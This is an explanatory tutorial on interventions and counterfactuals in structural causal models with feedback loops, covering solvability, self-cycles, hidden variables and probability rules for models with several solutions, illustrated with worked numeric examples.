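# Interventions in causal models with feedback loops

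## What is a structural causal model, and what does a loop add?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable in a system. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of the other variables and outside noise. The approach goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it the form that most people now use. Researchers in statistics, economics, epidemiology and computer science use these models to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system, such as by giving patients a drug or fixing a price. They call this outside change an intervention and represent it by replacing one of the equations and solving the new set.

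Most of the theory of causal models assumes that causes never form a loop. But the price of bread affects how much people buy, and how much they buy affects the price. When variables depend on each other like this, a model's equations can have one solution, several or none, and researchers disagree about what such equations describe. This section starts with the ordinary case, without loops.

### Equations, noise and arrows

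A convenient example comes from the University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides. A pupil receives some encouragement (E), does some homework (H) and gets an exam score (S):

- E = U_E
- H = 0.5E + U_H
- S = 0.7E + 0.4H + U_S

E, H and S are the endogenous variables, which the equations determine. The U terms are exogenous, which means they come from outside the model. They stand for everything the model leaves out, such as talent or a bad night's sleep. A complete SCM also has a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, so that it covers a population of pupils.

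Every SCM has a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second variable's equation depends on the first. Here the arrows are E → H, E → S and H → S. Merely appearing in an equation isn't enough. In a gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), one could add "0 × meat cooked" to the equation for the gas level, but the term makes no difference, so it adds no arrow. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) defines a variable as a parent of another unless the other's equation can be rewritten without it and keep the same solutions.

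We can solve the school model one equation at a time. Suppose a pupil called Joe has U_E = 0.5, U_H = 0.75 and U_S = 0.75. The first equation gives E = 0.5. Then H = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and S = 0.35 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.5. Each equation uses only the noise and values we have already computed. A model is acyclic if we can order its variables in this way, and it then has exactly one solution for every setting of the noise. The distribution of the noise therefore determines the distribution of all the other variables.

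Pearl (2017) stresses in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* that the equals sign in these equations runs in only one direction. The second equation can be rearranged as E = 2H − 2U_H, but nobody thinks that making a child do more homework raises the encouragement the child has had. Ordinary physical laws lack this direction. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the example of the gas law PV = kT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. If the gas is in a rigid container in a heat bath, V and T are fixed, so one solves for P, and pressure is the effect. If the gas is under a movable piston, P and T are fixed, so volume is the effect. In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon built a general method on this observation, in which the order of causes is the order in which one can solve for the variables. This method runs into trouble as soon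 as the model contains a loop.

### Intervening is different from observing

A hard intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the school model, do(H=2) replaces H = 0.5E + U_H with H = 2. This removes the arrow from E to H, since encouragement no longer affects homework, and the other two arrows stay. In a randomized trial, researchers aim for the same effect by having a coin flip, rather than the patient's education or insurance, determine who takes a drug. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, 2025) studies gentler interventions, which shift or rescale a variable's equation rather than replace it with a constant.

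Observing that H has some value leads to a different prediction of the score than setting H to that value. When all three variables are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise terms are independent, Pearl uses a rule that Sewall Wright devised in 1921, which adds up the contributions of the paths between homework and score. The direct arrow contributes 0.4, and the path that runs back through encouragement contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. So if a teacher observes that a pupil has H = 1, the best straight-line prediction of the score is 0.75. If the teacher instead imposes H = 1 on pupils regardless of their circumstances, the average score is 0.4.

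The missing 0.35 comes from encouragement, not homework. Pupils who do a lot of homework tend to have had more encouragement, which raises scores by itself. Comparing only pupils with equal encouragement brings the figure back to 0.4. We can sometimes use comparisons like this to learn the effect of an intervention without performing it.

### Keeping the noise and changing the equation

Counterfactual questions are about a particular case that has already happened. For example, if Joe did one unit of homework and scored 1.5, what would he have scored with two?

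If the teacher knows Joe's encouragement, homework and score, she can use the equations to calculate his noise terms: U_E = 0.5, U_H = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and U_S = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. These values describe Joe's circumstances, so she holds them fixed. She then replaces the equation for homework with H = 2 and solves for his new score, S = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction. Joe's score is higher than the population average of 0.8 under do(H=2) because the teacher has used information about him from the original outcome.

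The order of the steps matters. If a doctor treats a patient and then sees no recovery, the probability that the patient recovered after the treatment is trivially zero. But if the doctor first sees that a patient has not recovered and then asks whether treatment would have helped, the answer could be yes or no. The failure to recover is evidence about the patient, who may have a weak immune system or may not have been treated.

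Joe's data determine his noise exactly, which is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the data leave more uncertainty. Suppose that 11 percent of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6 percent of people who were not exposed. Ted was exposed and has cancer. The probability that he would have avoided it without the exposure could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1, because different equations for the disease fit the same percentages but give different probabilities for Ted. Determining his probability requires the equations themselves, as well as the averages under observation and intervention.

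Pearl defines the counterfactual value of Y, had X been x, as the solution for Y in the model with X's equation replaced by X = x. Bongers and colleagues get the same result by writing the equations twice, once for the actual world and once for the hypothetical one, with the same noise in both copies. Pearl's definition relies on the equations having exactly one solution, which is true of acyclic models.

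### Closing the loop

The definition of an SCM allows a further arrow from S back to E. Teachers may well encourage pupils who score well, so that E = 0.3S + U_E. Now E depends on S, S depends on both E and H, and H depends on E. No variable can be computed first, so the procedure that solved Joe's case in three lines cannot start.

Two variables are enough to see what can happen. None of these models has any noise.

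| Equations | Allowed values | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| X = Y, Y = X | 0 or 1 | two: X = Y = 0 and X = Y = 1 |
| X = Y, Y = 1 − X | 0 or 1 | none |
| X = 0.5Y + 1, Y = 0.5X | any real number | one: X = 4/3, Y = 2/3 |

Suppose X is 1 if Ann goes to a party and 0 if she stays at home, and Y is the same for Bob. In the model X = Y, Y = X, Ann goes exactly if Bob goes, and Bob goes exactly if Ann does. Either both go or both stay at home, and the equations don't determine which. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (Halpern, 2000) uses this pair of equations as an example of a causal model without a unique solution.

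If Bob's equation becomes Y = 1 − X, Bob avoids Ann while Ann still follows Bob, and no values of X and Y satisfy both equations. If Ann goes, Bob stays in, so Ann's equation requires her to stay in. If Ann stays in, Bob goes, so her equation requires her to go.

In the numerical model, by contrast, substituting 0.5X for Y in the equation for X gives X = 0.25X + 1, so the only solution is X = 4/3 and Y = 2/3. A model with a loop can therefore still have a unique solution.

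The number of solutions depends on the allowed values as well as on the equations. If X and Y could be fractions, Ann and Bob's contrary model would have the solution X = Y = 1/2. Halpern gives a similar model, X = Y and Y = −X with the values −1, 0 and 1, where X = Y = 0 is the only solution. Bongers and colleagues let the two variables in X = Y, Y = X range over all real numbers. Every pair of equal numbers is then a solution, and any probability distribution over such pairs fits the model, so the noise no longer determines how the endogenous variables are distributed. If X = Y is changed to X = Y + 1, the model has no solution.

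A solution of a model with a loop is a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself. The function here, f, combines the right-hand sides of all the equations, so it takes a complete assignment of values and returns a new one. For the numerical model, f(x, y) = (0.5y + 1, 0.5x). The pair (4/3, 2/3) is a solution because f maps it to itself, while (0, 0) is not because f maps it to (1, 0). *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes noise u and defines a solution as an assignment v that satisfies v = f(v, u). Solutions of acyclic models are also fixed points, but they can be found by solving the equations in order, whereas equations with a loop have to be solved together.

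Guessing values and repeatedly recomputing them from the equations sometimes leads to a fixed point. From (0, 0), the numerical model moves to (1, 0), then (1, 0.5), then (1.25, 0.5), and converges to the solution. But if the model X = Y, Y = X starts at (0, 1), the values swap forever, even though that model has two solutions. Recomputing is only a method of calculation. The equations do not include time, and whether a loop represents a process that settles down over time is a separate question.

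The definition of do(X=x) is the same in a model with a loop. In the model X = Y, Y = X, the intervention do(X=1) replaces X = Y with X = 1. The remaining equation then gives Y = 1, so the model has one solution instead of two. In larger models, an intervention can also remove the only solution or create extra ones. For this reason, Bongers and colleagues leave solutions out of their definition of an SCM. A set of equations with no solution is still a model, and one can still intervene on it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states that once feedback removes the ordering, one must add conditions to guarantee that a solution exists and is unique.

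### Two opposite meanings of "recursive"

In economics and the social sciences, a "recursive" model is one *without* loops. The term can confuse programmers, who call a program recursive if it calls itself. Williams (2015), in the university handout *Nonrecursive models (Extended Version)*, says that all effects in a recursive model must run in one direction. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, use "nonrecursive" for systems of interdependent variables, and Halpern treats "recursive" and "acyclic" as synonyms.

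The two usages are more alike than they look, since both involve computing values from values already known. A recursive program for factorials computes 3! as 3 × 2!, then 2! as 2 × 1!, and stops at 1. If each call has its own variable, the variables form a chain with no loop. A loop forms only if a call depends on the result for the same input.

"Nonrecursive" is also ambiguous. *Recursive and non-recursive models*, teaching material from the UK's National Centre for Research Methods, applies the word to models with feedback and to models with correlated error terms, even if their arrows form no loop. Bongers and colleagues count a model as acyclic, and so recursive, if its arrows form no loop, even if it has hidden common causes. A model called "nonrecursive" therefore may not contain a loop. "Cyclic" and "acyclic" are safer words for models, which leaves "recursive" for programs.

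### Where people find loops

The stock example is a market, where price and quantity depend on each other, and Halpern adds populations of rabbits and wolves. Weinberger's standard cases of feedback control are thermostats and cruise controls, and Saha points to networks of genes that regulate one another. In physical systems like these, the loop is often part of a description of the system at equilibrium, a state it stays in once it gets there. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) also mentions interactions so fast that they look instantaneous. Games contain another kind of loop, because the action that serves each player best, called a best response, depends on what the others do. *Equilibrium Causal Games* writes best responses as structural equations, while *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) warns that loops of this sort have a special form and may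 not suit arbitrary systems of simultaneous equations. An agent and a predictor who each reason about the other form a similar loop, at least in a model. Programs that call each other are a harder case. In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), Icard builds a four-line program about two neighbours, each of whom will help a third only if the other is not already helping. Its causal graph contains a cycle, yet the program runs from top to bottom and halts with a definite result. Icard distinguishes programs from equations because "structural equations do not simulate; they describe", and *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) later restricts its programs to those whose variables have a causal order.

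## When does an intervention leave no solution, or many?

A model with a loop can have exactly one solution and lose it as soon as someone intervenes. Three equations without noise are enough:

- X2 = X3 + X4
- X3 = −X4
- X4 = X2

These equations are a simplified version of a five-variable example in the 2021 paper by Bongers and colleagues, the main work on this question. Substituting −X4 for X3 in the first equation gives X2 = 0. The third equation then gives X4 = 0, and the second gives X3 = 0. The only solution is (0, 0, 0).

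If we fix X3 at 0, the remaining equations are X2 = X4 and X4 = X2, which hold whenever X2 and X4 are equal. The intervention gave X3 the value it already had, yet the model went from one solution to infinitely many. If we fix X3 at 1 instead, the remaining equations are X2 = 1 + X4 and X4 = X2. Together they require X2 = X2 + 1, which no number satisfies.

A second intervention restores a unique solution. With X3 and X4 both fixed at 1, only the equation for X2 is left, and it gives X2 = 2.

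| Intervention | Solutions (X2, X3, X4) |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) |
| do(X2=c) | (c, −c, c) |
| do(X4=c) | (0, −c, c) |
| do(X3=0) | (c, 0, c) for every number c |
| do(X3=1) | none |
| do(X3=1, X4=1) | (2, 1, 1) |

The case with infinitely many solutions depends on the lack of noise. If each equation has its own noise term, U2, U3 or U4, the whole model still has one solution for every value of the noise. But after do(X3=x), the equations for X2 and X4 can both hold only if x + U2 + U4 = 0. If the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, this has probability zero, so fixing X3 alone leaves no solution with probability one, whatever x is.

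### Why the definition leaves the solutions out

Definitions of an SCM commonly include the random variables that satisfy its equations. Under such a definition, do(X3=1) does not yield a model, because no random variables satisfy the new equations. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft of the 2021 paper, therefore removes the random variables from the definition, so that every intervention on a model yields another model.

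The 2021 definition treats a solution as a separate object from the model. The function f combines the right-hand sides of the model's equations, and a solution is a pair of random variables (X, E) in which E has the model's noise distribution and X = f(X, E) with probability 1. An intervention changes only f.

Another approach is to allow only models whose equations have exactly one solution, as Pearl's textbook definition does. Bongers and colleagues point out that this guarantees a single distribution before an intervention but generally not after one. The three equations above meet Pearl's requirement but no longer have exactly one solution under do(X3=1).

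### Solving part of a model

An intervention leaves some of the equations unchanged, so we need to know how parts of a model behave. We can treat any subset O of the endogenous variables as a box whose inputs are the noise and the variables outside O that its equations use, and whose outputs are the values of the variables in O.

The model is *solvable with respect to O* if some function g turns the inputs into outputs that satisfy O's equations, for almost every value of the noise and for every value of the outside variables. It is *uniquely solvable with respect to O* if those outputs are also the only ones that satisfy the equations. In symbols, where x_O stands for the values in O and f_O for the right-hand sides of their equations, unique solvability means

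x_O = g(inputs) if and only if x_O = f_O(x, e).

Plain solvability needs only the left-to-right direction. "Almost every" allows exceptions for noise values whose total probability is zero. The condition must still hold for every value of the outside variables, even values they would never take on their own, because an intervention could set them to those values.

The three-variable model is uniquely solvable with respect to all its variables, but it isn't solvable with respect to X2 and X4, because no values of X2 and X4 satisfy their equations when X3 = 1. If a model is uniquely solvable with respect to a set of variables O, then fixing all the other variables leaves exactly one solution, whatever values we choose for them.

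The function g also has to be *measurable*, a technical condition without which its outputs might have no well-defined probabilities. Anyone with actual equations would rather skip this and check whether they can be solved for each value of the noise. In principle that might not be enough, since one could pick a solution for each noise value so erratically that the picks don't form a random variable. Bongers and colleagues prove that one can always pick well. For a whole model, these three statements are equivalent:

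1. The model has a solution in the form of random variables.
2. For almost every value of the noise, the equations have a solution.
3. The model is solvable, with a measurable g.

A second theorem gives the condition for uniqueness. For any subset O of the variables, the model is uniquely solvable with respect to O if and only if O's equations have exactly one solution for almost every noise value and every setting of the other variables. When this holds for the whole model, all its solutions have the same distribution.

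When a model has more than one solution, some solutions may not be functions of the noise. In the *Supplement to "Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables"*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues give the equation X = X − X² + 1, which holds if X is 1 or −1. Choosing between the two values by a coin flip also gives a solution, but that solution is not a function of the noise, because the equation contains no noise.

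Solving the parts doesn't guarantee a solution for the whole either. Another example from the supplement comes to this:

- X1 = 1 if X2 = 1, and X1 + 1 otherwise
- X2 = X2
- X3 = 1 if X2 = −1, and X3 + 1 otherwise

The first two equations have one joint solution, with X2 = 1. The last two also have one, but with X2 = −1, so all three together have none.

### What must remain of a loop

Suppose a model has only two variables, with X = f(Y) and Y = g(X). If we fix X to x, only Y = g(x) remains, which gives Y one value. Fixing Y works the same way. Either intervention breaks the loop and leaves exactly one solution, even if the original model had none or many. For example, Ann and Bob's contrary party plans in the previous section had no solution, but if someone makes Ann go to the party, Bob stays at home.

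The same holds for larger models whenever the intervention cuts every loop, since the remaining equations can then be solved in order. An intervention can leave no solution, or many, only if at least one loop remains and its equations lack a unique solution of their own. The three-variable model has a short loop, from X2 to X4 and back, and a long one, from X4 through X3 and X2 back to X4. Fixing X3 cuts only the long loop. Before the intervention, X3 = −X4 cancelled the contribution of X4 to X2, so X2 had to be zero. Afterwards, X2 equals X4 plus a constant and X4 equals X2, so the equations don't determine either variable.

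Many models with feedback loops still have exactly one solution after an intervention. Bongers and colleagues describe a row of masses joined by springs between two walls. With three masses, identical springs and walls at positions 0 and 4, each mass comes to rest halfway between its neighbours, so the masses sit at 1, 2 and 3. If we hold the first mass at 2, the other two still depend on each other, but the only solution puts them at 8/3 and 10/3.

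To know how many solutions a loop has, we need its equations and the values its variables can take, not just its arrows. Halpern's model X = Y, Y = −X has one solution over the values −1, 0 and 1. Without 0, it has none, because X would have to equal its own negative. Any intervention gives either version exactly one solution. For example, do(X=1) gives Y = −1, and do(Y=1) gives X = 1.

### A test for linear models

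If every equation is linear, there is a mechanical test. Write the model as X = BX + ΓE, where the matrix B holds the coefficients of the endogenous variables and Γ those of the noise. For a subset L, let B_LL be the part of B that describes how the variables in L affect each other. The model is uniquely solvable with respect to L exactly if the matrix I − B_LL is invertible, where I is the identity matrix. If O is the set of remaining variables, the solution is

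x_L = (I − B_LL)⁻¹ (B_LO x_O + Γ_L e).

For the three-variable model, with the variables in the order X2, X3, X4, the matrix I − B is

```
 1  -1  -1
 0   1   1
-1   0   1
```

Its determinant is 1, so it is invertible and the whole model has one solution. To examine do(X3=x), delete the row and column of X3:

```
 1  -1
-1   1
```

This determinant is 0. Every other subset of the variables gives a determinant of 1, so fixing X3 alone is the only intervention that leaves no solution or many.

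A small change in a coefficient can remove this kind of failure. If we replace X4 = X2 with X4 = cX2, the second determinant becomes 1 − c. Under do(X3=1) the solution is then X2 = 1/(1 − c), which is 10 for c = 0.9, 100 for c = 0.99 and −100 for c = 1.01. An estimate of c from data will almost never be exactly 1, so the software will report a unique answer. But when c is near 1, a small error in c can greatly change the size of the predicted effect or reverse its sign.

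The matrix I − B_LL is invertible whenever the *spectral radius* of B_LL, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is less than 1. The inverse is then the sum I + B_LL + B_LL² + …, which adds up the effects of going round the loop once, twice and so on. For c = 0.9, the sum for X2 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For c = 1.1, the sum grows without limit, although the equations still have the unique solution X2 = −10.

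*SCOUT* (2026), which proposes a method for learning cyclic graphs from experiments, relies on a similar condition that also covers nonlinear equations. It assumes that the equations are *contractive*, meaning that they map any two assignments of values to assignments that are closer together. If the equations are still contractive after an intervention, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution. The assumption is stricter than necessary, since it excludes the model X = 2Y, Y = 2X, whose only solution is (0, 0) and which still has exactly one solution after any intervention.

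### Variables that depend on themselves

The argument that two-variable loops are harmless assumed that no variable appears in its own equation. Halpern's definition guarantees this, since each equation takes only the values of the other variables. Bongers and colleagues allow a variable to appear in its own equation, and they call an arrow from a variable to itself a *self-cycle*.

The five-variable example from Bongers and colleagues includes the equation X1 = X1 − X1² + αU², which simplifies to X1² = αU². For nonzero U, it has two solutions if α is positive and none if α is negative. If α is 0, the equation reduces to X1 = 0, which has no X1 on the right, so X1 has no self-cycle. Bongers and colleagues prove that, in general, a variable has a self-cycle exactly when its own equation does not determine it uniquely from the other variables and the noise. The equation X = 0.5X + 1 therefore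 has no self-cycle, because it simplifies to X = 2. In a linear model, a variable has a self-cycle only if its coefficient in its own equation is 1.

With self-cycles, two variables are enough for an intervention to go wrong. An example in the supplement amounts to

- X1 = X1 + X1² − X2 + 1
- X2 = 1 if X1 = 0, and X2 + 1 otherwise.

The second equation holds only if X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, and these values also satisfy the first. But do(X1=2) leaves X2 = X2 + 1, which has no solution, and do(X2=5) leaves X1² = 4, which has two.

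Economists' standard model of a market at equilibrium has a self-cycle in its equation for the price. Self-cycles can also appear when we remove variables from a model that had none.

### Hiding variables

Researchers often want a smaller model that leaves out variables they can't measure or don't care about. Removing these variables is called marginalisation. In the school model of the previous section, we can remove homework by substituting its equation into the one for the score, which gives S = 0.9E + 0.4U_H + U_S. The smaller model makes the same predictions about encouragement and scores as the original. Marginalisation always works if the model has no loops.

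Bongers and colleagues remove hidden variables from a model with loops only if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to those variables. They solve for the hidden variables and substitute the result into the remaining equations. The smaller model gives the same results as the original for every observation, intervention and counterfactual that involves only the remaining variables.

Hiding X2 in this way in the three-variable model gives X3 = −X4 and X4 = X3 + X4, so X4 now has a self-cycle. As before, do(X3=1) leaves no solution, because X4 would have to equal X4 + 1. A two-variable model that has no solution under an intervention may therefore be a larger model with one variable hidden.

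We can't hide both X2 and X4. The smaller model would contain only X3, and it would need to have no solution under do(X3=1). But that intervention replaces the model's only equation with X3=1, which always has a solution. The same argument applies whenever a model isn't solvable with respect to the variables we want to hide. Fixing all the remaining variables at certain values then leaves the full model with no solution, but an SCM for those variables alone always has a solution when they are all fixed.

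A model may have no solution under an intervention that nobody could carry out anyway. Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, give the example of atoms flowing into and out of a chemical system. Chemical reactions conserve atoms, so fixing both flows at arbitrary values could contradict physics. In such a case, it makes sense that the model has no solution. The modeller has to work out whether the contradiction reflects a real constraint or a badly chosen equation.

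### Effects that run against the arrows

In a model without loops, changing one variable can affect another only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. A model with loops can violate this rule even when its solution is unique. An example from Bongers and colleagues, slightly rewritten, has four variables:

- X1 = U
- X2 = 1 if X1 = X3, and X2 + 1 otherwise
- X3 = X3
- X4 = X3

The equation for X3 holds for any value of X3. The equation for X2 holds only if X3 = X1, so every solution has X3 = X1 and therefore X4 = X1. Setting X1 to 6 instead of 5 changes X4 from 5 to 6. Yet the only arrow out of X1 leads to X2, and no arrow leads from X2 to X3 or X4.

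The effect arises because X3's own equation does not determine its value, but an equation downstream does. The statistician Radford Neal found this behaviour first. His model in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2000) has no self-cycles, and every variable is 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. X4 and X5 are independent coin flips, and X2 belongs to a loop whose equations allow it to be either 0 or 1. Downstream, X6 and X7 form another loop, whose equations require X6 = X7 + 1 and X7 = X6 if X2 + X4 + X5 is 1. These contradict each other, so X2 must equal X4 + X5. Flipping X4 while X5 stays the same therefore flips X2, although no path of arrows leads from X4 to X2.

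Neal was writing about which variables are independent, and Bongers and colleagues worked out the consequence for interventions. They also give a condition that prevents it, which is that the equations for a variable and all its ancestors (the variables from which arrows lead to it) have a unique solution by themselves. Variables further down then cannot influence them. A linear model meets this condition whenever the whole model has a unique solution. Nonlinear models must be checked separately, and both of the models above fail the condition.

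### Simple models and their cost

Bongers and colleagues call an SCM *simple* if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. They prove in the supplement that it is enough to check this for single variables and for sets whose members can all reach one another by arrows within the set. Every acyclic model is simple, and so are the springs and Halpern's model with the values −1, 0 and 1.

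Simple models keep most of what makes acyclic models easy to use:

- They have exactly one distribution for observations, one for each hard intervention and one for each counterfactual.
- A hard intervention on a simple model gives another simple model.
- Any set of variables can be hidden, in any order, and the result is again simple. Its graph has no arrows beyond those we would expect from the paths through the hidden variables.
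- If changing one variable affects another, a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.
- A graph test called sigma-separation shows that certain variables must be independent.

Bongers and colleagues give an example of a simple cyclic model that doesn't meet their own definition, which requires the equations to be solvable for *every* value of the other variables. The model is X1 = U1, X2 = U2, X3 = X1X4 + U3 and X4 = X2X3 + U4, with independent normal noise. Solving the last two equations for X3 means dividing by 1 − X1X2. Without intervention, this is zero with probability zero, so the model as a whole is uniquely solvable. But do(X1=1, X2=1) leaves X3 = X4 + U3 and X4 = X3 + U4, which require U3 + U4 = 0 and so almost never have a solution. The model would be simple if X1 and X2 could only take values strictly between −1 and 1.

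How much is lost by using only simple models depends on what the models are needed for. Nothing is lost if the variables have finitely many values and every hard intervention must leave exactly one solution, because only simple models meet that requirement. Fixing all the variables outside a subset is itself a hard intervention, so the requirement amounts to the definition of a simple model. Halpern studies essentially the same class under another name.

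Most users don't need a model to be simple. The three-variable model isn't simple, because it isn't uniquely solvable with respect to one of its seven non-empty subsets of variables, but it gives clear answers as long as nobody fixes X3 alone. The market model isn't simple either, since its price has a self-cycle, yet it has a unique solution. The conditions for particular operations are also stricter than they need to be. Bongers and colleagues take the chain X1 = U, X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and add an unconnected variable with the equation X4 = X4. The model isn't uniquely solvable with respect to X2 and X4, so their theorem doesn't permit hiding them, but the smaller model X1 = U and X3 = X1 still gives all the right answers. They state that most of their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Later papers don't always make this distinction. *SCOUT*, for example, describes unique solvability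 of each strongly connected component as necessary for sigma-separation to work, which the 2021 paper doesn't prove.

Boeken and Mooij found the 2021 paper's conditions too strong for equations that describe random change over time. The 2021 definition allows exceptions for a set of noise values with probability zero, but that set must be the same for all inputs. Boeken and Mooij let the set depend on the input. They had to prove the main results again under this weaker condition, but it covers systems such as the repressilator, a genetic circuit in bacteria in which three genes suppress one another in a loop.

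This still leaves out every system with several equilibria. If Ann and Bob each go to the party exactly when the other does, the equations describe the situation correctly but have two solutions: both go or neither goes. Weakening the word "almost" would not make the solution unique. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) report in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* that existing frameworks treat a model's probabilities as well defined only when its solution is unique. Getting a single distribution for Ann and Bob therefore requires an additional rule for weighting the two outcomes.

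## What can still be predicted when there is no unique solution?

The model X = Y, Y = X implies that neither Ann nor Bob will go to the party alone, though it doesn't determine whether they will go. A model with several solutions still rules out some outcomes, which is sometimes all we need to know.

To bring in probabilities, suppose that Bob has to work on half of all evenings, as if a fair coin decided. U = 1 means that he has to work:

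- X = Y
- Y = X if U = 0, and Y = 0 if U = 1

On a working evening, the only solution is that both stay at home. On a free evening, there are two solutions, because either both go or neither does. How likely is Ann to go?

### Reporting every solution

The most cautious answer is a range. Ann never goes when Bob works. When he is free, they might always go, never go, or go some of the time. So the probability that Ann goes lies between 0 and 1/2.

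In general, an event's probability is at least the total probability of the noise values for which it happens in every solution, and at most the total probability of those for which it happens in at least one. *Probabilistic Answer Set Programming with Discrete and Continuous Random Variables* (2024) uses these bounds for logic programs with random inputs. Economists have the same problem with games that have several equilibria, and they call such models incomplete. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) adds the counterfactual quantity to the model as another unknown and looks for every value that fits the model's restrictions, which avoids simulating outcomes that the model doesn't determine.

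We can also bound the effect of an intervention. If someone makes Ann go, Bob goes whenever he is free, so his probability of going is exactly 1/2. Without the intervention, it is between 0 and 1/2. Making Ann go therefore raises it by at most 1/2 and can't lower it.

This approach assumes nothing about how a solution is selected, but it needs at least one solution for each noise value. If a noise value has none, every event is trivially true in all of its solutions, yet there is no solution in which the event is true, so the lower bound can exceed the upper bound. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) works with the whole set of distributions that fit a program, and defines that set only for consistent programs.

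### Guessing a value and keeping the right guesses

To get a single probability for each outcome, Ferradini and colleagues cut the loop, put a random guess in the gap, and keep only the cases where the guess is right. The idea comes from quantum teleportation, and physicists call the last step post-selection.

For the model X = Y, Y = X, without Bob's job, it works like this:

1. Toss a fair coin to get a guess R for Bob's action.
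2. Compute Ann's action from the guess, X = R.
3. Compute Bob's action from Ann's, Y = X.
4. Keep the case only if Y = R.

The guess is always right here, so "both go" and "neither goes" each have probability 1/2.

With Bob's job included, there are four equally likely combinations of U and R:

| U | R | X | Y | Guess right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
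| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Three cases remain, with probability 1/3 each. Ann goes in one of them, so her probability of going is 1/3.

We can get the same answer without any guessing. If P(u) is the probability of the noise value u, and N(u) is the number of solutions it has, then

Pr(x) = (sum of P(u) over all u for which x is a solution) / (sum of P(u)N(u) over all u).

In the example, the numerator for "both go" is 1/2 and the denominator is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 3/2.

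Ferradini and colleagues prove that it doesn't matter where one cuts the loops, or whether the guess comes from a fair coin. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the even treatment of solutions is built into the method. Their definition requires a biased guess to come with a test that cancels the bias. If the guess is 1 two-thirds of the time, for instance, one has to throw away half of the correct 1s.

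The rule covers only variables with finitely many values, because a guess at a continuous quantity has probability zero of being exactly right. It also excludes models in which no noise value of positive probability gives a solution. For example, if Ann follows Bob and Bob avoids Ann, the guess is always wrong, so no cases remain.

### Should the noise change?

Bob has to work in only one of the three cases that remain in the table, so his probability of having to work has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. The formula multiplies the weight of each noise value by its number of solutions, so the noise keeps its original distribution only if every noise value has the same number of solutions.

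This is hard to accept if the noise really comes from outside. Bob's employer decides when he works, so he will work on half of all evenings, however many ways he and Ann could spend the others. Bongers and colleagues require a solution to have the model's noise distribution, so the result isn't a solution by their definition.

The problem gets worse if we apply the rule to interventions. Whether Ann is made to go or to stay at home, there is one solution for each value of U, and Bob's probability of working is 1/2 again. So forcing Ann to stay at home would raise the chance that Bob has to work from 1/3 to 1/2, though nothing in the equations lets her affect his job.

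Counterfactuals make the problem worse because they need a second copy of the equations with the same noise. Even if the second copy has no intervention, a free evening now has 2 × 2 = 4 solutions and a working evening has one, so the probability that Bob works falls to 1/5. Asking a hypothetical question would therefore change what we believe about his actual job. Ferradini and colleagues developed their rule for passive observation and leave interventions to future work, so they don't make these claims, but anyone extending the rule will have to deal with these problems.

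A simple alternative leaves the noise unchanged. In *SMProbLog*, Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023) give the example of Diane, who finds Hotel X too expensive with probability 0.6 and Hotel Y too noisy with probability 0.7. Either complaint sends her to the other hotel. With probability 0.42 she has both complaints but must still choose one hotel. They split the 0.42 evenly, so Diane stays at Hotel X with probability 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49. They justify this by the maximum-entropy principle, which is to choose the most even distribution that fits what we know.

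The same even split for Ann and Bob gives these results:

| Method | Ann goes | Bob has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Even split for each noise value | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rule of Ferradini and colleagues | 1/3 | 1/3 |

(The program by Totis and colleagues wouldn't itself give 1/4 here. It accepts only "stable models", which exclude solutions where facts are true merely because they support each other, so Ann and Bob would always stay at home.)

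Both ways of assigning probabilities depend on how we count solutions. In the earlier example X = Y, Y = X, Ann goes with probability 1/2. Suppose we add two guests, Carl and Dana, who don't influence Ann or Bob. Carl goes exactly if Ann and Dana both go, and Dana goes exactly if Carl does. If Ann stays at home there is one solution, and if she goes there are two, since Carl and Dana can both go or both stay at home. Her probability of going rises to 2/3 because we chose to describe two more people, while the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

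Keeping the noise distribution unchanged is harder when some noise values have no solution. Suppose Ann does what Bob does, while Bob does what Ann does if U = 0 and the opposite of Ann if U = 1. There are two solutions for U = 0 and none for U = 1. Ferradini and colleagues' rule gives U = 0 a probability of 1, even if U is a fair coin flip. Totis and colleagues instead keep U's distribution unchanged and assign a probability of one half to a separate "inconsistent" state.

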